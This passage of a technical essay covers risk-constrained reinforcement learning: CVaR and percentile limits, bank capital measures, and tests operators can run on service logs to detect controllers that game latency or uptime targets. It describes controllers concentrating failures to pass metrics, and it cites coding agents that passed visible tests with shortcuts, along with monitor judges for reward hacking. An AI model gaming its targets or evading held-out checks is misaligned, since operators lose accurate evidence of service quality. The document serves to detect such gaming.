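*Z* is the cost or latency, α is the share of worst outcomes, and ν is a trial threshold. The term max(0, *Z* − ν) is the excess over the threshold, and E averages it over all outcomes, including the many with no excess. Dividing by α gives the average excess for the worst share alone, and adding ν converts that back to a cost or latency.

In the ten-level example, the cheapest percentile policy has nine levels at 200 ms and one at 2,000 ms. With α = 10%, a threshold of 200 ms gives 200 + 180/0.1 = 2,000 ms, a threshold of 100 ms gives 2,900 ms, and one of 2,500 ms gives 2,500 ms. The minimum is 2,000 ms, the latency of the worst level. Every threshold from 200 to 2,000 ms gives this minimum, and the lowest of these, 200 ms, is the 90th percentile.

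The original paper assumes that no single cost value has a positive probability. When one does, CVaR may have to count only part of an outcome, as Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) explain in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*. The worst 15% of the ten levels consist of level 10 and half of another level, so their average is (0.1 × 2,000 + 0.05 × 200)/0.15 = 1,400 ms.

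An optimiser can adjust ν together with its other decisions. If the losses are convex in those decisions, the whole problem is convex, and the optimiser cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Losses are not convex in the weights of a neural network, so learning controllers that use one do not have this guarantee.

Multiplying the formula by its Lagrange multiplier λ gives the previous section's linear penalty on the excess, with a weight of λ/α. But here the excess is measured from ν, a percentile of the controller's own results, instead of from the operator's limit of 200 ms.

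### The ten load levels with a tail limit

A tail limit does little to protect ordinary service because the threshold for the tail depends on the controller's own results. With ten equally frequent levels, the worst 10% of intervals are those at the slowest level. If the only limit is that their average may not exceed 400 ms, the controller saves capacity by letting every level except level 1 rise to 400 ms. Level 1 stays at 200 ms because it already has the minimum of one unit.

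| Limit | Average capacity | Latency at level 10 | Mean latency | Intervals over 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of intervals over 200 ms | 4.6 | 2,000 ms | 380 ms | 10% |
| Worst 10% average at most 400 ms | 2.8 | 400 ms | 380 ms | 90% |
| Worst 10% average at most 240 ms | 4.6 | 240 ms | 236 ms | 90% |
| Mean at most 219 ms | 4.6 | 309 ms | 219 ms | 60% |
| Percentile limit plus 400 ms tail limit | 5.0 | 400 ms | 220 ms | 10% |

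With both limits, the controller meets the target exactly at levels 1 to 9 and provides 5 units at level 10. The percentile limit protects ordinary intervals, and the tail limit stops the controller from abandoning the peak. Setting the tail limit to 200 ms would also satisfy the percentile target, but it would take 5.5 units and leave the 10% allowance unused.

A tail average (CVaR) can still hide an extreme case. If an operator measures 100 intervals, the worst ten average 400 ms when nine of them take 200 ms and one takes 2,200 ms. CVaR gives every millisecond within the tail the same weight, as a linear cost does, so it discourages such extremes only if each added unit of capacity saves less time than the one before. Sarykalin and colleagues describe how to impose several CVaR limits at once, so an operator could add a second, higher limit for the worst 1%.

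### Tail limits and measurement windows

Suppose an operator limits the CVaR of total downtime per month. If the controller's later behaviour is fixed, an extra minute of downtime then has the price

(λ/α) × P(the month's total exceeds ν).

With α = 10%, the penalty on further downtime is about λ at the start of the month. It falls towards zero if the month's total is likely to end below ν, and rises to 10λ once the total has passed ν. As with a penalty for violations beyond an allowance, the controller keeps limiting downtime after a bad start, but it can still use up any downtime left below ν before the reset.

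### Early algorithms and what they found

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) presents algorithms for both percentile and CVaR limits. During training, the CVaR version adjusts the threshold ν, the controller's behaviour and the Lagrange multiplier λ. The version that updates at every step also gives the controller its running total of cost, because the effect of further cost on the tail depends on how much the episode has already incurred. Chow and colleagues proved that, under technical assumptions, their algorithms converge to locally optimal behaviour.

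Chow and colleagues tested controllers on a problem in which a buyer had up to 20 steps to purchase goods whose price doubled or halved at random. One set of controllers had to keep the average cost of the worst 5% of cases at or below 3, and another had to keep the chance of the cost reaching 3 under 5%. They trained each kind with two methods: policy gradient, which learns from complete episodes, and actor-critic, which also learns to predict future costs.

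| Limit | Actor-critic: mean cost | Actor-critic: worst 5% | Policy gradient: mean cost | Policy gradient: worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 3.33 | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| Percentile | 1.82 | 4.01 | 1.99 | 2.06 |
| CVaR | 1.34 | 2.21 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The actor-critic controller with the percentile limit resembles Basak and Shapiro's investor. It lowered the 95th percentile from 3.22 to 2.30, but its worst cases had higher costs than with no limit. This is weak evidence that it learned to exploit the percentile, because the controller with the CVaR limit also met the percentile limit, and at a lower mean cost. The percentile-limited controller had therefore settled on a poor solution. With policy gradient, the two limits led to almost the same tail.

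*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) presents a controller that predicts the mean and variance of its future cost. If costs follow a normal distribution, the average of the worst 10% is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations, and the controller keeps this figure below the limit. In the test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal and incurred a cost of 1 for every step inside a hazard. The limit was 15, and each controller had 300 test runs.

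| Controller | Mean cost | Worst 10% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Limit on the mean | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Limit on the worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Limit on the worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The controller with a limit on the mean met it, but 99% of its total cost fell in the worst tenth of runs. Those runs had 2.5 times the cost of the worst runs of the controller with no limit. A mean limit neither rewards nor prevents such concentration. Training luck may explain part of the result, since a limit on the worst 90% of runs is almost the same as a limit on the mean, yet it led to a much smaller tail and more reward. The controller with the strictest limit kept its worst runs within that limit but earned less reward than any other trained controller.

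This method's normal distribution can fail when costs have a heavy tail or several peaks, as *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) notes. In a follow-up, Yang, Simão and colleagues themselves found that the normal distribution may underestimate the cost, and that learning the cost quantiles directly makes the controller more cautious.

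### Methods that limit only a percentile

Some algorithms constrain only the percentile itself, so they don't limit how bad outcomes beyond it can be, as a constraint on the whole tail is meant to do. In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold. They argue that this is the right target for a self-driving car, whose makers need to limit the probability of an accident.

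Jung and colleagues tested their algorithm on three simulated robot tasks with a threshold of 15. An algorithm that limited the mean kept the mean close to 15 but exceeded the threshold in about 35% of episodes. The new algorithm exceeded it in close to the permitted 10% or 20% of episodes. In the simplest task, it also earned more reward than Yang and colleagues' controller. Jung and colleagues attribute this to making full use of the permitted violations. Their main results give the share of episodes over the threshold, but not how far those episodes exceeded it.

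*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) also targets a percentile, but uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of an extreme outcome using the mean and variance. For any distribution, the 90th percentile is at most the mean plus three standard deviations. Extreme outcomes raise the variance, so keeping this bound below the limit gives the controller some incentive to avoid them, even though the percentile itself doesn't depend on their size.

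### When can a controller bring its tail within the limit?

Tetteh and Fleming provide the broadest recent test. They set a limit of 25 violations per episode of up to 1,000 steps for simulated robots, and called a controller safe only if the worst 10% of its episodes averaged no more than 25. They first tested five standard algorithms that limit the mean number of violations, on three tasks in which a robot must reach goals or buttons without entering hazards. The worst 10% of episodes averaged between 110 and 455 violations, 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. All but one of the controllers also exceeded the limit on average across all episodes. The exception averaged 19 violations overall but 139 in its worst 10% of episodes, and it earned about a ninth of the best controller's reward.

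They then tried four stronger approaches, in 38 training runs:

- setting λ from the worst of the most recent episodes;
- predicting the distribution of future cost and penalising its upper end;
- pursuing reward only in situations where the controller expects to stay safe;
- showing the controller how much of its cost allowance remains.

None brought the tail within the limit. On the task with the most runs, stronger penalties pushed the reward towards zero while the worst tenth stayed above about 130 violations.

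The design that shows the remaining allowance also has a flaw seen in monthly targets. Once an episode exceeds its allowance, the controller receives a fixed penalty at every step in place of its usual reward. The allowance cannot recover within the episode, so further violations add nothing to the penalty. Tetteh and Fleming do not test whether this contributed to the failure.

Strong penalties for risk can also stop a controller from trying actions it needs to learn about. The algorithm in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore steers the controller, during training, towards actions that might turn out better than they look. Tetteh and Fleming combined an adapted version of this method with a penalty on the predicted tail, and compared the combination with a standard algorithm that limits the mean.

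| Task | Limit on the mean: reward | Limit on the mean: worst 10% | Tail penalty: reward | Tail penalty: worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running under a speed limit | 3,255 | 597 | 2,868 | 0 |
| Hopping under a speed limit | 1,164 | 97 | 2,877 | 1 |
| Reaching goals among hazards | −0.2 | 475 | 4.6 | 358 |
| Pushing a box among hazards | 0.0 | 76 | −0.1 | 204 |

The new controller was safe in every training run on three of four movement tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. It was not safe on any of the four tasks with hazards. When pushing the box, it averaged only 20 violations per episode, but nearly all of them fell in the worst tenth of episodes.

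The gains on the movement tasks do not show that a tail limit is necessary. In the running task, the standard algorithm averaged 308 violations, so it failed to meet even its own limit on the mean. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the tail penalty with one on the mean, their controller was still safe in both tasks they checked. Giving the standard algorithms a stricter mean limit also worked in single training runs.

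Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a controller can control its tail only if it can reliably complete an episode both safely and well. In the running task, all test episodes were safe, with high reward. In one of the hazard tasks, the controller sometimes combined safety with high reward, but only 7% of episodes were safe. Adding hazards to an easier task, from one to four to eight, left the reward almost unchanged but raised the worst tenth from 41 to 82 to 177 violations. (This comparison used one training run per setting, and a run with two hazards did not fit the trend.)

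A service would be in a similar position if its peak load exceeded what it could handle. If it had at most 4 units of capacity at level 10, latency at that level could not fall below 500 ms, so no training method could meet a 400 ms limit.

### Too few bad episodes to learn from

A CVaR estimate uses only the worst outcomes, so it needs much more data than a mean. Tetteh and Fleming ran 100 test episodes per controller, so each tail figure averages the worst ten. If the excess over the 90th percentile is exponentially distributed, such an estimate has a standard error of about 44% of the average excess. A busy service has millions of requests, but many of the slow ones may come from the same outage. If the limit applies to monthly totals, ten months of data include only one month in the worst tenth.

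Strict limits are harder still because violations are rare. Suppose a controller may violate its limit in one episode out of 1,000 and training uses batches of 100. If violations occur at exactly the permitted rate, about 90% of batches contain none, and λ falls. When a batch contains one violation, its violation rate is ten times the permitted rate, and λ jumps. Tangri and Calliess found that estimates based on counting violations or on CVaR become unstable when violations are rare, while their bound based on the mean and variance remains stable.

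One response is to learn a model of the whole cost distribution and calculate the tail from that. According to *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), this avoids the long series of trial runs that direct methods often need. But the controller then depends on the model. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that if Yang and colleagues' controller underestimates its tail early in training, the penalty stays too low and violations follow. The paper's own algorithm sets λ from the costs of actual episodes, although Tetteh and Fleming note that its main results report only mean costs.

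Training on the worst episodes can also waste what the controller learns from good ones. In the CVaR formula, an episode with a cost below ν has no excess, so small changes in the controller's behaviour there don't affect the tail term. If a controller minimises only the CVaR of its total cost, and the worst tenth of episodes are those with the heaviest load, it may try a better way of handling requests under light load without training ever reinforcing it. Constrained algorithms reduce this problem because the reward still comes from all episodes.

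### Splitting a whole run into steps

RL algorithms work step by step, and they can divide the mean of a total exactly between steps because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The tail of a sum does not divide this way. Suppose a service has a 10% chance of 100 minutes of delay in the morning and, independently, the same chance in the afternoon. The worst 10% of mornings average 100 minutes of delay, as do the worst 10% of afternoons, so the two tail averages sum to 200. But both delays occur on only 1% of days, so the worst 10% of whole days average 110 minutes. A controller that added up the two tails would reserve far too much capacity.

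Chow and colleagues solve this for CVaR by letting the controller observe its running total, which enlarges the state space. Jung and colleagues add an extra cost to each step so that the step costs add up to the percentile. The right extra cost depends on the controller's current behaviour, so the method is approximate and works best when each update changes that behaviour only slightly.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) instead limits the CVaR of individual steps, which makes the constraint easy to divide. But such a limit cannot distinguish scattered violations from concentrated ones. Suppose 100 episodes of 1,000 steps contain 4,000 violations of equal size. The worst 10% of steps include all the violations, whether they are spread evenly at 40 per episode or fill four entire episodes. The worst 10% of episodes, however, average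 40 violations when they are spread evenly and 400 when they are concentrated. For the same reason, a limit on the slowest 1% of requests in a month does not prevent one long outage.

Discounting can create a further mismatch. Tetteh and Fleming trained their controllers with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, but the final evaluation counted all violations in an episode equally.

### The Basel Committee's change of measure

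Banking regulators made the same choice between a percentile and a tail average. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international capital standards, used to use VaR at the 99% level to determine how much capital banks must hold against trading losses. In 2012 it proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall (CVaR), because VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond the percentile. Its 2016 standard uses the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

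Sarykalin and colleagues described the danger in 2008. They cite a study of a loan portfolio in which minimising VaR left losses in the worst 1% of cases about 16% higher than minimising CVaR did. In their own test with ten bonds, the difference was 13%. They also note that a trader, who can lose a job but doesn't pay for the losses, may prefer VaR, while the company's owner has good reason to prefer CVaR.

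Replacing VaR at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5% changes little for portfolios with ordinary risks. If losses are normally distributed with a mean of zero, VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall is 2.34. With a much heavier tail (a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom), expected shortfall is about 7% higher than VaR. The change therefore mainly affects banks whose losses are rare but large.

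Critics of expected shortfall object that it depends on the part of the distribution that banks know least about. Sarykalin and colleagues accept that a poor model of the tail can make CVaR misleading, and in one of their hedging tests a measure based on VaR performed best on new data. They also cite a study that found VaR estimates more stable than CVaR estimates at the same level, especially with heavy tails, but they consider the comparison unfair because the two measures then describe different parts of the distribution.

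Another objection is that forecasts of expected shortfall are harder to back-test, meaning to compare with a bank's later losses. Losses should exceed a correct 99% VaR on two or three of 250 trading days, and a supervisor can count those days. Testing expected shortfall at 97.5% means averaging about six losses, and a single huge loss can dominate the average. In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved that no scoring rule can rank forecasts of expected shortfall alone, although scoring rules can rank forecasts of percentiles. Later work showed that forecasts of expected shortfall and VaR can be scored together.

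The Committee kept percentiles for back-testing. Banks set their capital by the average size of extreme losses, while supervisors check the models by counting how often losses exceed VaR. A model that predicts the right number of bad days can pass even if it underestimates how bad they are.

An operator who measures every request can calculate the tail average directly, without a forecast. But a controller that acts on a predicted tail, like the one Yang and colleagues built, can have the same fault as the bank's model. If it underestimates the worst costs, counting how often costs exceed its predicted percentile would not reveal the error.

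## How can an operator detect hidden violations?

An operator who looks only at the share of late requests cannot tell how late they were, but the service's logs usually contain this information. A few simple tests can show whether a controller concentrates its failures, though each result can also have a cause other than gaming.

### A spike just inside the limit

A controller that works to a limit produces a spike in latencies just inside it, like the spike in English hospital waits just before four hours. The spike alone is weak evidence of hidden violations, because a controller that always complies can produce one too. In the ten-level example, the percentile policy that uses the least capacity has a latency of exactly 200 ms at nine levels, while the always-compliant policy that uses the least capacity has 200 ms at all ten. Latencies beyond the limit are more informative. A service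 that is short of capacity usually has many near misses, at 210 or 250 ms. A controller that abandons late requests leaves a gap in that range and a cluster of very late or unfinished requests further out, although client programs that give up after a fixed time can produce a similar cluster.

Social scientists use similar tests to look for p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until a result counts as statistically significant. In *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022) calculated how p-hacking changes the distribution of published results, and found that tests can have quite low power to detect it. A visible hump at the threshold appears only in special cases. Researchers who stop at the first significant result are easier to detect than those who run several analyses and report the best one. Elliott and colleagues also warn that caliper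 tests, which compare the number of results just inside and just outside the threshold, can flag a hump that p-hacking did not cause.

Small samples are a further problem. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) applied a caliper test of the standard width and found only three estimates close enough to the threshold to count. An operator has millions of requests but only 12 monthly scores a year, so a spike in scores just above the target could take years to show.

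### How late are the late requests?

The average excess among violations is their total excess latency divided by the number of violations. In the ten-level example, it is 2 ms if the controller narrowly misses the limit at level 10 and 1,800 ms if it abandons that level, although 10% of intervals are violations in both cases.

The average lateness of late requests can also rise when the service improves. Suppose 100 requests are 10 ms late and 10 are 1,000 ms late, an average of 100 ms. If an engineer fixes the cause of the small delays, the average rises to 1,000 ms, even though total lateness falls from 11,000 to 10,000 ms. An operator should therefore track both figures.

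Measuring software and faulty hardware can also cause very long delays. *Tell-Tale Tail Latencies* (2021) found that OLTPBench, a popular program for testing databases, recorded delays caused by its own garbage collection, in which a program pauses to free unused memory.

### Where and when do violations occur?

Violations at peak load may mean that the controller is no longer pursuing the latency target or that the service has run out of capacity. The controller's actions help distinguish the two. At level 10, the controller uses one unit of capacity in the first case and all available units in the second. The operator therefore needs to log capacity and priorities alongside latency.

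A comparison between customers should cover the same hours. In the earlier call-centre example, the daily averages hid most of the gap between the two groups at the peak. Some customers get slower service because they send larger requests or are further away, so the operator should compare similar requests from the same region.

To check whether the controller is gaming the reset, the operator can sort violations by the time and allowance left in the window. In the earlier example with ten intervals and one permitted violation, the controller fails in 20% of first intervals. In the last interval, it fails 90% of the time if the permitted violation is still unused and never if it has just used it up. Heavy load at the end of the month, such as from payroll runs, would raise violations whether or not any allowance is left. Engineers would produce the same pattern as the controller if they saved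 risky software releases for the end of the month, when they know how much allowance is left, so the log should also record releases.

### Shifted windows and other percentiles

An operator can recompute the metric over windows that start on other dates. The 86.4-minute outage around midnight passes a 99.9% target in both calendar months, but a 30-day window starting mid-month includes the whole outage, and the result is 99.8%. If outages are unrelated to the calendar, shifted windows should miss the target about as often as calendar months do. Routine maintenance on the last night of each month could cause a difference without any gaming.

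Other percentiles can reveal a cliff just beyond the target, such as the jump from 200 to 2,000 ms in the ten-level example. A cliff can also occur without gaming, for instance if 10% of requests need data from a slow disk. The operator can distinguish the two causes by temporarily changing the target. If the allowance drops to 5%, a cliff created by the controller should move to the 95th percentile, while one caused by the disk should stay where it is.

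High percentiles need enough data. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) omits p99 because its lightest tests had fewer than 200 requests, so one or two of them would determine the figure. *Your Load Generator is Probably Lying to You*, High Scalability's summary of a talk by Gil Tene, points out that operators also can't get a monthly percentile by averaging the percentiles of shorter periods. They need the raw measurements or detailed histograms.

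Tene also advises operators to always keep the maximum delay. A user who makes 200 requests in a session has an 18% chance of at least one being slower than the 99.9th percentile, assuming delays are independent.

### Windowed user-uptime

*Meaningful Availability*, the paper by Hauer and colleagues, presents a metric that combines several of these checks. It first calculates how long the service was up for each user. The time between two consecutive requests from a user counts as uptime if the first succeeded and as downtime if it failed. If the gap is longer than a cutoff, the user was inactive and the gap does not count. For Gmail the cutoff is 30 minutes, because 99% of gaps between a user's requests are shorter. The overall figure is

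user-uptime = Σ uptime(*u*) / Σ [uptime(*u*) + downtime(*u*)],

where the sums cover all users *u*. The second step examines every window of a given length *w* within a month or quarter and keeps the worst:

MCR(*w*) = min *A*(*t*₁, *t*₂) over all windows with *t*₂ − *t*₁ = *w*

*A* is the availability between two times, and MCR stands for minimal cumulative ratio. The operator calculates the MCR for window lengths from a minute to the whole period and plots the results as a curve.

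Suppose two services are each down for 43.2 minutes in 30 days, one in a single outage and the other for 1.44 minutes at the same time every day. If users are equally active throughout, the worst windows are as follows:

| Window length | One long outage | A short outage every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 28% | 97.6% |
| 1 day | 97% | 99.9% |
| 30 days | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A monthly target covers only the last row. A long outage also bends the curve at about the length of the outage. Hauer and colleagues call this bend a knee.

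The metric has gaps of its own. If the operator calculates it separately for each calendar month, it splits an outage around midnight on the last day, so a quarter is safer. A user whose request fails and who stays away for an hour adds no downtime, because the gap exceeds the cutoff. (In Google's tests, longer cutoffs made no significant difference.)

### What the metric found at Google

Hauer and colleagues compare Google Drive and Hangouts in a month when both had an availability of 99.972%, a figure rescaled to protect company data. The curve for Hangouts had a knee at four hours, which pointed to a single long episode. Drive's curve had no clear knee because its downtime came from many short failures, which would continue every month until engineers fixed their cause.

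In another case, 1% of users made 62% of all requests, so the plain success rate mostly reflected the service those users received. A controller rewarded on that rate would gain as much reward, on average, from serving one of them well as from serving about 160 other users well. The success rate can also understate how well most users are served. At a customer with more than 100,000 users, an outside program kept retrying failed mailbox downloads for a handful of them. The customer's overall success rate fell sharply, while user-uptime fell much less.

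Comparing the two metrics also helped engineers separate two faults. A problem with Drive began on day 4 of a month and seemed to last until day 26. But the metrics diverged on day 18, and engineers found that an attempted repair had introduced a second fault that day.

These cases involved ordinary faults, so they show that the metric can reveal concentrated downtime but not how well it detects a controller that games its target. Google took about a year to introduce the metric across its office software, mostly because engineers had to decide which operations to count. *User Uptime in Practice* (Mukherji, 2021) reports that Pinterest also adopted user-uptime after finding that the success rate was a poor guide to users' experience.

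### What providers can promise and customers can check

Mogul and Wilkes note that providers often have to aggregate measurements to save money, and that five-minute data can't be used to check a promise about network speed in every minute. They suggest measuring less often when an SLO is not at risk. If a controller games its target, measuring less often could remove detail just when the metric looks good.

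Customers also usually depend on the provider's own measurements. Mogul and Wilkes argue that customers should not rely on a provider to report whether it meets its SLOs, and should prefer targets they can check themselves. Some targets are almost impossible to check in time. For example, a customer may discover only years later that stored data is lost. Third-party audits may be necessary in such cases.

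Many performance targets also depend on what customers do, so providers are reluctant to guarantee them. Mogul and Wilkes propose pairing each service level that customers can expect with a rule that customers must follow. For example, a provider would not have to limit packet loss while a customer's machines flood one receiver with simultaneous traffic. This shares the risk fairly, but it also means that some failures no longer count, so an auditor would also need to see the excluded periods.

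Operators may be able to test an SLO by comparing its history with support tickets and outage records. A rise in complaints while the metric stays flat would suggest that the metric misses something, though a confusing new design could also increase complaints.

### Requests missing from the log

All these tests fail if the worst requests are not in the data. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests. It rejects 10, another 20 time out, and it answers the other 970, 965 of them within the limit. The score is 99.5% if the operator counts only answered requests and 96.5% if all of them count. Without the full count, a language-model server could raise its score by abandoning late requests.

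The operator needs to link each retry to the original request. If a request times out after one second and the retry takes 50 ms, the user has waited 1,050 ms, but the server may record a fast success. The operator should count all the attempts as one request and measure its latency from the start of the first attempt. A request that is still open when the window ends counts as a violation if it has already waited longer than the limit.

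Regular test requests can fill gaps in the data when users stop trying during an outage. They work well for simple systems such as networks. But Hauer and colleagues report that Google, despite years of effort, could not make them represent real use of its office software.

### Load tests that wait for each reply

Before deployment, operators often test a service with a program that generates requests. A *closed-loop* generator waits for a reply before sending the next request, while an *open-loop* generator sends requests on schedule, whether or not replies have arrived. In Tene's example, a service receives 100 requests per second and answers each in 1 ms for 100 seconds, then freezes for 100 seconds. The closed-loop generator records the freeze as one slow request.

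| | Requests | Mean latency | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, closed-loop test | 10,001 | 11 ms | 1 ms |
| Freeze, requests on schedule | 20,000 | 25 s | 98 s |
| No freeze, but 5 ms in the second half | 20,000 | 3 ms | 5 ms |

If an engineer replaces the freeze with 5 ms responses, the closed-loop p99 rises from 1 ms to 5 ms, so the engineer might undo a large improvement.

The error can be just as large in real tests. *The Cost of Garbage Collection for State Machine Replication* (2024) compared versions of a database written in C++ and Java, with so little memory that Java had to pause often. By default, the standard benchmark YCSB reported a p99 of 5 ms for C++ and 8 ms for Java. When the experimenters measured from the time each request should have started, C++ stayed at 5 ms and Java rose to 966 ms.

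*Open Versus Closed* (Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter) found that at the same load, mean response times can be ten or more times lower in a closed loop than in an open one, because the queue can never be longer than the number of simulated users. Closed loops also hide the effects of scheduling. If users never pause between requests, mean response time is the same for every order of service, as long as the server is never idle while work is waiting. Such a test could make a controller's priority rules look harmless.

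*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) requires open-loop tests for language-model services because, in a closed loop, an overloaded server receives less work and its tail latency looks healthy. But *LLMRunner* (Upadhyaya and Mishra, 2026) argues that a closed loop with pauses is more realistic for chatbots, whose users read each answer before replying. Schroeder and colleagues describe a compromise in which new users arrive regardless of how fast the server responds, but each user waits for a reply before sending another request during a visit. This keeps the pauses without capping the number of users in an overload.

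### Keeping a measure out of the reward

An operator can detect failures that the controller's reward doesn't cover by tracking a measure the controller doesn't optimise. Adding that measure to the reward may fix the failure, but the measure then no longer provides independent evidence. Suppose a controller has a p99 limit of 200 ms, and the operator sees that p99.9 is a minute and limits it to one second. Out of 10,000 requests, 90 may now take up to a second, but the slowest ten can still take a minute without raising either percentile. The operator then needs a new check, such as the maximum.

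Some metrics that help operators detect violations make bad rewards, because a controller can improve them without improving the service. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are each 1,000 ms late, so the average lateness among late requests is 1,000 ms. A controller rewarded for lowering this average could make 90 punctual requests 1 ms late. The average would fall to about 101 ms and the service would still meet its p99 target, but no user would be better off.

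Engineers can also make a measure less reliable as an independent check without putting it in the reward. If they train ten controllers and choose the one that scores best on a held-out measure, they have selected for that measure, much like researchers who report the best of several analyses.

The closest evidence on held-out checks comes from programs that write code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three commercial coding agents on 145 clearly defined problems and hid some of the tests. Nine solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and four of these were honest attempts with faults such as a missed special case. Three others passed the hidden tests too, although they relied on shortcuts that do not solve the problem in general. Language models that judged the code were better at detecting misbehaviour, and adding the hidden tests helped little,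 but the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases.

The hidden tests came from the same set as the visible ones, so they could miss the same failures. Measuring a service's p99 on a separate sample of requests would have the same weakness, because the slowest 1% of that sample would still not count. The held-out measure should be a different statistic, such as the total excess or the worst hour.

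When gaming is rare, even a test with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets the cutoff for its model judges so that they wrongly flag 5% of innocent cases. If an operator's test had the same error rate and checked 1,000 windows, ten of which involved gaming, it would raise about 50 false alarms. Even if it caught all ten, five out of six alarms would be false.

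No published study seems to have measured how often tests on service logs detect a controller that games its target. An operator could measure this in a simulator by running one controller known to abandon peak load or exploit the reset and another that merely lacks capacity, then checking whether the tests can tell them apart.
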